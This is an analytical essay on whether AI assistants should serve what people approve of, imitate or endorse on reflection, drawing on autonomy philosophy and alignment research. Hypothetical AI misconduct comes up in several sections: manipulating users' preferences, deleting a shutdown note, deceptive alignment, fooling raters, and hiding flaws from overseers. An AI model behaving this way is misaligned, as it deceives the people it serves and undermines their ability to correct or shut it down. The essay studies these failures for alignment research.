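OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which accompanied the October 29, 2026 version, OpenAI says it wants models to use good judgement where their instructions run out while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight." OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach and explains it as helping people pursue what matters to them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

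*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI criticizes a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", because such a model is least useful in cases its users didn't fully anticipate. OpenAI also warns against a model that decides for itself what people truly want or how society should develop. It asks the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. For example, the model can point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email. But it shouldn't act on a prediction of the user's eventual choice as if the user had already made it.

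OpenAI thus rejects first-glance approval as the target and uses a prediction of considered approval to decide what to point out to the user. The user then decides, within the limits that OpenAI and the developer have set. The warning about future society also counts against acting on a predicted idealized verdict. Mowshowitz sums up the position as warning people that they are being idiots and then letting them be idiots. In Dana's case, the model should tell her about the fees and the oven, but it shouldn't reject the scheme for her if she still wants it.

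Christiano's Arthur goes further by acting on the predicted rating itself. The two approaches often lead to the same behaviour, since a Dana who likes to make her own decisions will rate "tell Dana and wait" highly. They differ when asking is slow or impossible and the model has to act on its best guess. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The Spec also describes intended behaviour, which OpenAI acknowledges its released models don't yet fully reflect, as the German news site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out.

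Anthropic's equivalent document for Claude is a constitution, which Mowshowitz contrasts with the Spec for its emphasis on character and virtue. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude not to take high-stakes actions on its own that its principals have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. Claude has to predict how they would answer now, with little or no reflection. The rule works as a veto, so Claude must avoid forbidden actions but doesn't have to find the action its principals would rate highest. Anthropic sets a more demanding standard for reliance on Claude, which people should be able to endorse on reflection. It doesn't specify how long they should reflect or with what help, so the phrase could mean considered or idealized approval. In everyday cases a few minutes would probably be enough, as when someone who asks for code considers whether they would rather have learned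 to write it themselves.

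## Reflective endorsement in the philosophy of autonomy

Philosophers debating autonomy, a person's capacity to govern their own life, asked what it means to endorse something on reflection long before AI companies used the phrase. People sometimes act on cravings, phobias or habits they would rather not have, and philosophers disagree about what makes a motive a person's own. Many appeal to endorsement, the person's acceptance of the motive on reflection. Approval, by contrast, is a rating of an action and does not directly assess motives.

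### Three addicts

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), an essay that Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will* with a reply of his own. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is about one's own desires. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to feel a craving for a drug so that he can understand his addicted patients. The doctor doesn't want to take the drug, so he hopes the craving won't move him to act. If he wanted it to move him to act, he would have what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

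Frankfurt then compares three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants the second desire to win. When he gives in, he feels that a force other than his own has moved him. The "wanton" addict may have the same two desires, but he doesn't care which wins. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. Frankfurt says this addict takes the drug of his own free will, even though he couldn't resist it, because he wants the craving to move him.

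All three take the drug, so an AI system that learned only from their behaviour couldn't tell them apart.

### Values and reasons

In his reply, *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson distinguishes wanting something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet but see no value in doing so. Watson takes a person's values to be the principles and ends that they would say, when calm and not deceiving themselves, make up a good and defensible life. On his view, a person acts unfreely when something other than these values moves them.

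Watson also thinks Frankfurt misdescribes how people decide. In his view, they usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and rarely which of their desires they want to act on. If Watson is right, an overseer's considered rating of an action can express her values directly, without her having to rank her desires.

Christine Korsgaard applies a test to each motive separately. A person who notices an impulse can step back and ask whether it is a reason to act. She answers by asking whether she could adopt the principle of acting on it as a law for herself. In an example Korsgaard takes from Plato, refusing to return a borrowed weapon fails the test if the borrower simply wants to keep it, but passes if the owner has gone mad and may hurt someone. The result also depends on the person's practical identity, Korsgaard's term for a description under which she values herself, such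 as parent or citizen. Someone who sees herself only as the steward of her own interests will endorse selfish motives, so Korsgaard needs a further argument to show that everyone has moral obligations.

### An argument for serving what people endorse

These ideas suggest an argument about what an AI assistant should aim at:

1. Respecting a person means serving the attitudes they stand behind.
2. People stand behind the attitudes they endorse on reflection.
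3. So an assistant that respects a person should serve what they would endorse on reflection.

The unwilling addict shows the appeal of the first premise. If he asks his assistant to order the drug and it complies, it helps satisfy a craving he is struggling against.

But respect involves more than serving the right attitudes. Someone may wholeheartedly endorse a wish to hurt a neighbour, and an assistant should refuse to help. People are also entitled to make their own decisions, including ones they don't think are best. Watson later accepted that a person can fully embrace a course of action because it is fun or thrilling, while judging another course better. If Dana takes an afternoon off when she thinks she should be doing her accounts, an assistant that cancels her time off to serve her "real" values disrespects her.

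The second premise ties standing behind an attitude too closely to endorsing it. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Frankfurt came to treat identification with a desire as acceptance, which doesn't require approving of the desire or thinking it important. Dana can accept her love of trashy crime novels as part of who she is without thinking well of it. People also act on many motives without reflecting, such as those Frankfurt mentions who are naturally moved by kindness when they want to be kind. Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asks Korsgaard why the reflective self has to grant or withhold endorsement when it could remain a passive observer.

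Reflection can also lead people to abandon attitudes they should keep. Korsgaard describes a lawyer whose client has left his money to medical research. The lawyer finds a later, valid will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, and she could easily destroy it. She disapproves of injustice, but she has read David Hume and believes she disapproves only because unjust acts usually do harm. Destroying the will would be secret and useful, so she stops trusting her disapproval. Korsgaard asks why the lawyer should stop there, since she could equally question whether usefulness is a reason to act. An assistant that predicted what she would endorse might help her destroy the will or carry it out, depending on how long it assumed she would reflect.

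Finally, the conclusion is about what people *would* endorse, while the second premise is about what they *do* endorse. The argument works only if people already endorse the attitudes they would endorse on reflection, even those they have never considered. This is plausible when a minute's thought would settle the matter, but much less plausible when the reflection would take years.

### Why should a second-order desire have authority?

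The unwilling addict's wish to be rid of his craving is itself a desire. Watson asks why it should count for more than the craving just because it is about another desire. The addict could be a wanton about his second-order desires too, not caring which of them prevails. He could have a third-order desire in favor of one of them, but the same question would arise about that desire, and so on without end.

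Frankfurt had anticipated this in 1971. He replied that a person can identify "decisively" with a desire, and that this commitment leaves no further questions to ask at higher levels. Watson called this arbitrary, because refusing to ask further questions doesn't give the last desire any authority. According to Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt later conceded that his notion of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure".

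In his improved answer, Frankfurt compares reflection to arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures several times can reasonably stop once she is confident that another check would give the same result. A person can likewise stop reflecting when she has no remaining conflict about what she wants and expects more reflection to change nothing. Frankfurt calls this state wholeheartedness, and later explained it as a kind of satisfaction in which a person has no active interest in changing her attitudes.

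The comparison with checking a sum supports stopping only if the method of checking is reliable. A sum has a correct answer whether or not anyone feels sure of it, and a person can feel sure because she is tired or because someone has silenced her doubts. Scanlon also observes that Frankfurt's interest shifted from whether people own their desires in a sense that matters for moral responsibility to an ideal of psychic health. A healthy state of mind may be worth having, but that alone doesn't explain why an assistant should defer to it.

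Wholeheartedness may not be an ideal. Feldman and Hazlett, in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, argue that being torn between desires sometimes contributes to a person's well-being. Dana may be torn between her bakery and her children because she loves both. An assistant that sought her wholehearted endorsement could get it by talking her out of caring about one of them.

Watson stops the regress differently. Judging something worthwhile is already more than wanting it, so a value doesn't need a higher-order desire to back it up. A person can question any of her values, but only by relying on other values she still holds. This explains why her values represent her own point of view, but it doesn't settle whether she acquired them in an acceptable way.

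### Endorsement that someone else has implanted

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the state conditions people from infancy to love the lives it has assigned them. Watson notes in his introduction to *Free Will* that its citizens might well have the desires they want to have. They would then be free on Frankfurt's account. Watson adds that the objection applies equally to his own account, since conditioning can instil values too.

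Alfred Mele makes the problem more precise in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). In his example, Ann is a philosopher who chose to devote herself to her work. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares about other things and publishes less. Their dean hires brainwashers, who give Beth a set of values just like Ann's without her knowledge. When Beth reflects on her new devotion to philosophy, she endorses it completely. Ann's devotion seems to be her own in a way that Beth's doesn't, but an account based only on a person's present attitudes can't distinguish the two cases. Mele concludes that the history of an attitude also matters.

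Frankfurt disagrees, at least about moral responsibility. In a footnote to his 1971 essay, he supposes that someone deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict. He thinks both of them may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. Even if he is right, the person who caused the addiction can't cite the addict's delight as permission. The designer of an AI system that might change its users faces this issue of permission, whatever the answer about responsibility.

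In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman proposed that a desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist its development when attending to the process, or wouldn't have resisted if they had attended to it. This historical condition also requires that their ability to reflect be unimpaired, and that their reflection be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Beth's devotion fails the condition because she would have objected to the brainwashers who instilled it if she had noticed them. A taste for music that grew out of years of happy listening meets the condition.

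The condition gives odd results for people who resist something and are later glad of it, such as a child who hates her piano lessons and becomes a devoted pianist. Christman's later version asks whether a person who reflected on how an attitude developed would feel alienated from it. The pianist passes this test, but so would Beth if a thorough brainwasher made sure she felt grateful. Christman can reply that such brainwashing impairs her reflection, but deciding whether it does requires a standard of sound reflection that doesn't depend on Beth's own satisfaction.

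Oppression can shape people's attitudes without anyone brainwashing them. Watson describes people who are averse to divorce only because of their upbringing. They see no justification for staying married, and their values still oppose the aversion. But an upbringing can shape values as well. In *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973), Thomas Hill describes a wife who defers to her husband in everything and is proud to do so. She wants to have the desires she has, she acts on her values, and she might learn the full history of those values without feeling alienated from them.

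Natalie Stoljar argues in *Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition* (2000) that preferences based on oppressive norms are not autonomous. If so, endorsing a preference does not make it autonomous, however carefully the person has reflected. Bernard Williams suggested judging a society's values by whether people flourish when they live by them. Either approach gives an assistant grounds to question the wife's deference, but also a justification for overruling her in the name of her autonomy. The assistant could instead tell her about choices she has never considered and leave the decision to her, although its choice of what to mention would also influence her.

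### Acts, motives and processes

Dana's assistant has spent a year showing her stories about bakers who opened a second shop and prospered. It left out the ones who went bankrupt. Dana now wants a second shop, and she can judge three different things:

| What she judges | Her question | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| The act of signing a lease | Should the assistant do this? | Yes, with a rating of 0.9 |
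| Her ambition | Do I want this desire to move me? | Yes, she likes being ambitious |
| The year of one-sided stories | Is this an acceptable way to shape what I want? | No, she feels tricked |

The answers can vary independently. Dana could be glad she is ambitious and still reject this lease because the rent is too high. She could find nothing wrong with her thrifty upbringing and still wish she worried less about money.

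An approval-directed agent predicts only the rating in the first row, and 0.9 may be an accurate prediction. The agent would learn of Dana's objection to the stories only if she found out about them or if someone had asked her to rate "show Dana only the success stories" as a separate action. If someone had asked her, it would matter whether she gave that rating before or after seeing the stories.

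### Which version of the person should judge?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes one fixed reward function. They write the reward as

R<sub>θ</sub>(s, a, s′)

where s is the current state, a is the AI system's action and s′ is the state that follows. The θ stands for the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, so the same action can get different scores from the person before and after a change.

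In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob as he is now scores the first showing at −100, but once he is a conspiracy theorist, he scores each further showing at +100. If each score comes from Bob as he is at that step, three showings earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, although he would have objected at the start.

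Letting the original person judge everything can also fail. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but he will then hate the life. An assistant that serves the original Derek will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though the later Derek scores every step at −10.

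They compare eight answers to the question of who should judge:

| Whose judgement counts | Its appeal | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | They are living through that moment | The system may convert Bob |
| The person at the end | They can look back on everything | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | Later changes can't sway the verdict | It can lock in old values or trap Derek |
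| The person as they would have developed without the system | It leaves room for natural growth | The system can't help them grow in better ways |
| The person at each moment, provided the system leaves their natural development unchanged | It rules out influence | The system can often do nothing useful |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | The system can't plan slow manipulation | Some influence, such as clickbait, pays off at once |
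| One version that the designer selects | It works if the designer chooses well | The designer must decide whose values are right |
| Every version the system could bring about | No version is worse off than without the system | Often only inaction is acceptable |

In the last proposal, a policy is acceptable only if

expected reward of the policy under θ ≥ expected reward of inaction under θ

for every cognitive state θ that the system could bring about. Among the acceptable policies, the system picks one that can't be improved for any version without making another worse off. This protects Bob, because his present self vetoes the conspiracy theories. But a version that exists only as a possible result of manipulation gets a veto as well. A tutoring system might have to do nothing because it could conceivably produce a student who resented having learned anything.

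The examples are deliberately simple, so they prove that each rule can fail but don't show how often it would fail in practice. Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer already knows the reward function of each version of the person and how each action would change the person. Since the rules can fail even with this knowledge, better predictions of what people want wouldn't remove the difficulty.

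The numbers alone do not settle whether the influence on Bob is desirable. Carroll and colleagues point out that his example can keep exactly the same mathematical structure under a different story, in which the influence seems desirable. Philosophers face the same problem with Ann and Beth, who have the same present attitudes and differ only in their histories. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people's reward functions assign scores to changes from one reward function to another. Bob could then object to the conversion itself, much as Dana objects to the one-sided stories. But these scores can change too, so the designer still has to decide whether to ask Bob before or after his conversion.

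In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish preference changes due to new information from changes in what a person values. If Dana drops a plan because she has discovered its hidden fees, an assistant can reasonably serve the better-informed preference. But people's values also change through drift, through a new way of life, or on purpose, as when someone practises an art in order to appreciate it. The later preferences need not be better informed or more rational than the earlier ones. Averaging over a person's past, present and future selves requires a weight for each and treats them as separate people.

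Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather align an assistant with the ideal of a good assistant than with anyone's preferences. Such an assistant admits when it doesn't know which option is better and helps the person make an informed choice. It lets their values change through acceptable kinds of exploration and reflection without manipulating them, and it refuses to harm others. Society would have to decide which kinds are acceptable, so the person whose mind is changing would not have the final say. This is an advantage when a single assistant might influence a single user, but it would help less if assistants used by millions of people gradually changed society's standards too.

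Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves. One of their cases illustrates what an assistant might consider. Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later tells it to ignore that instruction and order a burger. Her first instruction deserves some weight because she foresaw the change and rejected it. It deserves less weight if she has since recovered, and more if the assistant spent the months in between soothing her worries about her health.

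## Imitating the overseer compared with seeking the overseer's approval

An assistant can also do without Dana's ratings. It can study what she does in each situation and learn to do the same, which researchers call imitation learning. Let s be a situation, h the action the overseer took in it, and π(a | s) the probability that the system takes action a there. The two training aims are then:

imitator: choose π to maximize the average of log π(h | s)

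approval-directed system: choose π to maximize the average of V(a), where the system picks a using π

The first formula scores the system on how probable it made the overseer's action, and the second on how the overseer rates the system's action. Suppose Dana answers 80% of complaints with a refund and 20% with a free cake. The imitator scores best by giving those replies the same probabilities. If Dana would rate the refund 0.6 and the cake 0.9 after thinking it over, the approval-directed system always sends a cake.

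The imitator needs demonstrations, and Dana's old emails contain thousands. The approval-directed system needs ratings of actions it might take, including bad ones Dana would never take herself, and each rating takes her time. In *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano considers the objection that both kinds of data are hard to collect, while plenty of data about people's goals already exists. He replies that maximizing approval isn't much harder than inferring a person's goals from their behaviour.

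### When the learner can't finish what it copies

A perfect copy of Dana never does anything Dana wouldn't do, so it won't plot to take over the world unless she would. But in *Against mimicry*, Christiano explains why this guarantee fails for a machine that can't match its user's abilities. He imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person takes about 3 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time; otherwise, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to build a tower that stands, but it can fail exactly as the person does.

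A robot that imitates the person does best by failing every time, because a collapse matches 5% of the person's trials and a slow tower matches none. Even if the robot had a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding when it hurried, it should still always hurry, because building slowly would lower the probability of both outcomes the person produces, a quick tower and a collapse. The robot therefore copies the first moves of a method it can't finish, although a simpler method would have worked.

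A rating avoids this. If the person rates a fast tower 1, a slow tower 0.9 and a collapse 0, the robot gets 0.9 for building slowly and almost nothing for hurrying.

Small language models show a similar problem. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained models of several sizes to copy solutions to 7,500 maths problems. The solutions were either short or long, with the long ones including more checking and reflection. The students' average scores on five maths tests were:

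| Student (billions of parameters) | After copying long solutions | After copying short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, came close to reproducing Christiano's robot. They isolated the changes in a small student's weights (its adjustable numbers) that go with a long, reflective style, and added them at double strength to a student that had learned to give short answers. That student began using words like "wait" early in its solutions but rarely finished them. Even students that copied the shortest solutions scored lower than before training in six of nine pairings of teachers and students.

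Searching for a high rating is also risky, because the robot may build a tower that only looks sound from where the rater is sitting. A robot that imitates a person has no reason to build such a tower, because the person never builds one.

### Meeting halfway

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggests that approval suits weak reasoners, which are unlikely to fool their users, while imitation suits very powerful ones, which can copy them. But a real system may be able to manipulate its user and still be unable to stack blocks as fast. For such cases he adds a third character to Hugh and Arthur, an AI evaluator called Eva, and has them play a game:

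1. Hugh and Arthur each attempt the task.
2. Eva looks at the results and guesses who produced which.
3. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh tries to pass for Arthur, but he must always succeed at the task.
4. They all learn from the result and play again, until Eva can't tell the two apart, Hugh can't succeed while looking like Arthur, or Arthur can't look like Hugh.

With the blocks, Eva first learns that the towers built quickly are Hugh's, so Hugh slows down to 10 seconds. Eva can now recognize Arthur by his collapsed towers, and he learns to build slowly too. He has been rewarded only for passing as Hugh, not for building a tower that stands.

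Hugh, the human being imitated, has to understand which of his behaviors distinguish him from the AI. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano describes a video game in which Hugh sometimes collects a star, which the AI player can't learn to do. If Eva, the judge who tries to tell them apart, decides that anyone who collects a star is human, the AI may chase stars and score very few points, even if it could match Hugh's score by other means. Hugh can fix this by inspecting Eva's rule and not collecting stars.

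Once Arthur is trained, occasional checks are enough, as they can be with ratings. In a check, the system pauses before carrying out an action x. Hugh studies the situation without seeing x and, with Eva's help, produces his own action x′. Eva then guesses which action is Arthur's. Arthur scores 1 if she is wrong and −1 if she is right.

Christiano calls the combined abilities that the game can draw on the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur. The intersection can achieve a task X if Eva *cannot* learn to divide the ways of achieving X into two sets, H and A, such that:

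- Hugh can't learn to achieve X by any method in A
- Arthur can't learn to achieve X by any method in H

Suppose Hugh and Arthur can both learn to build slow towers. If Eva puts slow towers in H, Arthur has a method in H, and if she puts them in A, Hugh has a method in A. No division leaves Arthur without a method in H and Hugh without one in A, so the intersection can build towers. But if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Eva can put walking in H and crawling in A, and the intersection can't move.

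The intersection can therefore be much weaker than either of them. Hugh may also need AI assistants to work out how to do a task in Arthur's way, and Christiano is unsure how often the system could keep improving from there. There is some evidence that easier demonstrations help. When Li and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter student on a mix of one long solution for every four short ones, it scored 45.9, higher than with either kind alone. But they didn't tailor the solutions to what the student could do, as Hugh would.

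### Would a good imitation be safe?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator of humans would very probably not take over the world and let humanity die out. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. An imitator that did both would be imitating humans extremely badly, and an advanced one should imitate them well. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano makes a related argument about both imitation and approval-seeking, saying that a system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they would neither kill the user nor approve of it.

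One weakness of imitation is that no demonstration shows what a person would do if they suddenly could take over the world. An imitator in that position would have to extrapolate, and some people might well take over. But a system that learns to act like ordinary people has no obvious way to gain such power.

One of the six counterarguments that Cohen and Hutter answer, from David Krueger (2019), is that "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would". A learner that prefers simple explanations might therefore adopt the first and pursue X without human limits. Cohen and Hutter reply that the learner has to explain all its data, and no human has ever behaved optimally in the sense of taking over the world to be sure of success. A theory in which people act like humans in most situations and like perfect optimizers in a few would be clumsy.

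*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that an ideal imitator can still give some probability to clumsy explanations of a person's behaviour. This imitator considers every explanation that a computer program could express and gives simpler ones more weight. Any explanation can be extended with the clause "after event E, maximize reward instead", and if E has never happened, no past data can count against that clause. If the clause takes 100 bits to write, the new explanation keeps at least 2<sup>−100</sup> of the original's weight, or about one part in 10<sup>30</sup>, however much data the imitator has seen.

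A pure imitator would almost never act on so small a probability, so the theorem adds little support to Krueger's argument. But developers can train an imitator further to maximize a reward, with a penalty for departing from what the imitator would do. The trained system can then follow the clause every time for a total penalty of about 100 bits over its whole lifetime. Cohen and colleagues point out that developers build leading language models in roughly this way. In an experiment with the model Mixtral, they found that the imitator tended not to rule out simple behaviours and that further training exploited this, with bad but not catastrophic results. Cohen and Hutter's safety case therefore doesn't apply to a model that starts as an imitator and then learns to seek reward.

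An imitator can also ask for help when it is unsure. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model of Dana assigns probability 0.8 to sending a refund and 0.2 to sending a cake, while another assigns 0.5 to each. The imitator sends a refund with probability 0.5, sends a cake with probability 0.2, and asks Dana with the remaining probability of 0.3.

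Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove an upper limit on the probability that the imitator causes an event that would be unlikely if the demonstrator were acting, provided that the imitator considers the demonstrator's true policy as a possibility. The imitator also asks questions less often over time. In a simulated travel agency, it asked for help about 490 times in roughly 12,000 restaurant requests, and no client left. However, the general method requires too much computation to run exactly, so engineers would have to approximate it.

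Another counterargument adapts the idea of deceptive alignment from Hubinger and colleagues (2019). Training might produce a network containing a "subagent" with a goal of its own. The subagent would let the network imitate well during training so that training wouldn't change its goal. It would then pursue that goal once the system was deployed.

Cohen and Hutter give two answers. The first is that a subagent has no reason to believe it runs on a computer on Earth and will still exist after the next training update, because it is only useful for making the current prediction. This is less convincing for language models, which have to predict a lot of text about how companies train and release AI systems. Cohen and Hutter could still reply that a subagent could know all this without working out how its own choices affect the world.

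Their second answer is that some other part of the network must do the imitating. During training, the subagent only approves that part's output, which they say a rock could do, so training should repurpose the subagent's weights for something more useful. They admit that this is "not a knockdown argument", partly because the subagent and the imitating part might share weights. But Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that deception might happen, so their counterargument shows that this failure is possible without showing that it is likely.

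### Copying someone who keeps learning

An imitator might be safe and still lack people's ability to keep learning. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, imagines a language-model-style network watching another program learn the video game Breakout from scratch. The other program improves by changing its weights over a million steps. Engineers then freeze the imitator's weights and ask it to carry on in the same way. It would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes without changing its own weights. Byrnes considers this impossible in practice, although an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do it.

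He thinks the same applies to copying people. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but it can't imitate the month of learning, at least not in a way that would extend to someone who spends years building a new field.

One critic replied that a model can write notes to itself and build on them. Byrnes asks readers to imagine giving a linear algebra textbook to a model that has never encountered the subject. He expects that the model wouldn't understand the book or its own notes on it, because its weights would stay the same. Nobody has run this experiment. Byrnes accepts that models can imitate a few weight updates using only the text in their context, so the dispute is about how many they can imitate this way.

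Engineers could keep updating the weights while the system works, but Byrnes would then credit the learning to the updating algorithm and not to imitation. Continual updating is also hard to do well. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, still call gaining new skills and knowledge without losing old ones a fundamental challenge for models. Approval doesn't solve this problem, and a frozen prediction of Dana's ratings would go out of date too. But a system trained on ratings can use any learning method that leads to actions Dana rates highly, so it doesn't have to copy the way she learns.

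### Ideas the overseer never had

Suppose Dana's oven stands idle every night, and a nearby café would pay $500 a month to use it. Dana has never thought of this, but she would rate the idea 0.95. A perfect imitator of Dana wouldn't suggest it, because she wouldn't, but an approval-directed system would, as long as the idea was among the options it considered. The system chooses as Dana would if she had looked through all of those options first.

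Imitators sometimes outdo their teachers. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), models with 7 to 32 billion parameters copied the reasoning of weaker models and became better at it than their teachers, presumably because the examples drew out abilities they already had. They improved at a task the teachers were already attempting, which is different from proposing something the teachers would never think of. To get the café idea from an imitator, a designer could have it copy Dana working with AI assistants that might suggest the idea to her.

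Seeking approval has a limit here too, because the overseer can't approve of an idea until she understands it. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes imagines an AI system that is inventing nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". Its overseer doesn't know what the phrase means, so predicting her rating doesn't help the system decide whether to explore the idea. She would have to learn new physics before she could judge it, whereas Dana could judge the café's offer as soon as she read it.

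## Does seeking approval keep an AI from pursuing ambitious plans?

Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more influence and no risk of being switched off. Even a machine built only to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from turning it off. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on this point: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Such aims are instrumental, and much of the appeal of approval-direction is that it seems to take away the reason for them. Put together from Christiano's essays, the argument runs:

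1. An approval-directed agent chooses each action only by the rating it expects for that action.
2. Gathering power or preventing a shutdown may bring higher ratings later, but later ratings add nothing to the rating of the present action.
3. So the agent does these things only if the overseer would rate them highly in themselves.
4. Overseers give very low ratings to taking power without permission and to resisting shutdown.
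5. The agent always has a better-rated option, such as asking or doing nothing.
6. So the agent neither takes power without permission nor resists shutdown.

Suppose Dana has left herself a note to cancel her AI assistant's subscription tomorrow, and the assistant could quietly delete the note. It expects a rating of 0 for deleting the note, because Dana would be appalled if she thought about it, and 0.8 for answering the day's emails. If she forgets to cancel, it can expect about 0.8 a day for another 300 days. An agent that maximizes its total rating deletes the note, because 240 is more than 0.8, while an approval-directed agent compares only the ratings for the two actions, 0 and 0.8, and answers the emails.

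Christiano discusses a similar case in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*. An agent has firm instructions to turn off but believes it would serve its users better by staying on. It shuts down if the user would rate that higher than staying on. His other case comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, who imagined an AI system that takes its user's brain apart to learn everything in it about what the user wants. Christiano says it is easy to predict that the user won't approve.

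Christiano accepts that a user could, on reflection, approve even of the brain plan, but only if they thought the AI system had good grounds for its confidence and the matter was urgent enough. He thinks a machine *should* take drastic action under exactly those conditions. He concedes that this leaves the hard part to the overseer. This approach doesn't explain how a reasoner can recognize that its own thinking may be flawed and act cautiously as a result.

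An AI system that lets people correct it and switch it off is called corrigible. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano broadens the term to include keeping users informed and helping them stay in control. He argues that an approval-directed agent needs no special mechanism to be corrigible, because it turns off when its overseer prefers it to. He contrasts this agent with a machine that shares its overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only because correction serves them. A slight difference in values could make that machine and its overseer adversaries.

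### Landing in the crater

Christiano expects a careless overseer to get a half-hearted assistant. If he is right, people should notice the fault quickly, unless the overseer has approved of hiding it. But a machine with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because people who noticed it would change the goal.

Arbital's *Act based agents* describes the possible interpretations of what people want as a landscape, in which the right one is surrounded by a "massive crater" of wrong ones that are good enough. A machine anywhere in the crater will still ask users what to do and avoid manipulating them, and its remaining mistakes will be corrected over time. If Dana's assistant wrongly believes that she likes formal emails but knows that she wants to hear about misunderstandings, it will sooner or later ask her whether she does.

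By 2017 Christiano was calling the crater a "broad basin of attraction" and extending the idea to machines that design other machines. An agent with a slightly distorted copy of Dana's preferences would normally pass the distortion on to its successor. But a corrigible agent knows that she would want a more accurate copy, so it tries to build a successor that understands her better. Christiano admits that this is a simplification, because some small changes to a machine's design would throw it out of the basin, and designers have to make sure the likely errors aren't of that kind.

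Jeremy Gillen argues against this view in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a new cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Once lake tests stop revealing leaks, the builders need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. The storm corresponds to the conditions an AI system faces after it has run many large research projects, helped to redesign itself and thought hard about its own situation. Developers can train away each fault they see, but they often can't tell whether they have removed its cause or taught the system to pass the test.

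Gillen concludes that the iterative path is almost certain to fail. He reached this estimate by imagining faults that could survive every test, a method he acknowledges can mislead in either direction. His point about testing is stronger than the estimate. In the crater, a flawed machine helps its designers find the flaw. But if the flaw appears only in circumstances that neither the machine nor its designers have encountered, the machine has to guess about it just as they do.

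### Goals inside the predictor

To predict Hugh's ratings, Arthur may need some goal-directed reasoning, such as choosing a calculation because it will improve the prediction. IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents* lists two resulting worries. The agent is still maximizing something, so it may have the usual faults of maximizers. It may also develop goal-directed parts that eventually overpower the approval-seeking layer around them.

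Christiano largely accepts that hard prediction needs some goal-directed thinking. His reply in *Abstract approval-direction* is to ask what standard the internal decisions should meet. With V(a) again standing for the overseer's rating, a designer has two options:

- **Rate the result:** choose every internal step to maximize V(a), for the action a that the system finally takes.
- **Rate each step:** define a separate function Vᵢ for each internal decision i, and choose the step x that maximizes Vᵢ(x).

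Suppose Dana's assistant is drafting a reply about a ruined wedding cake, and one possible step is to work out what she overlooks when she is tired. If Dana rates only the final reply, this step is useful because it helps the assistant find a reply she will rate highly. If she rates each step, she gives this one a 0. Christiano prefers rating each step because a system built that way wouldn't look for mistakes in its overseer's ratings.

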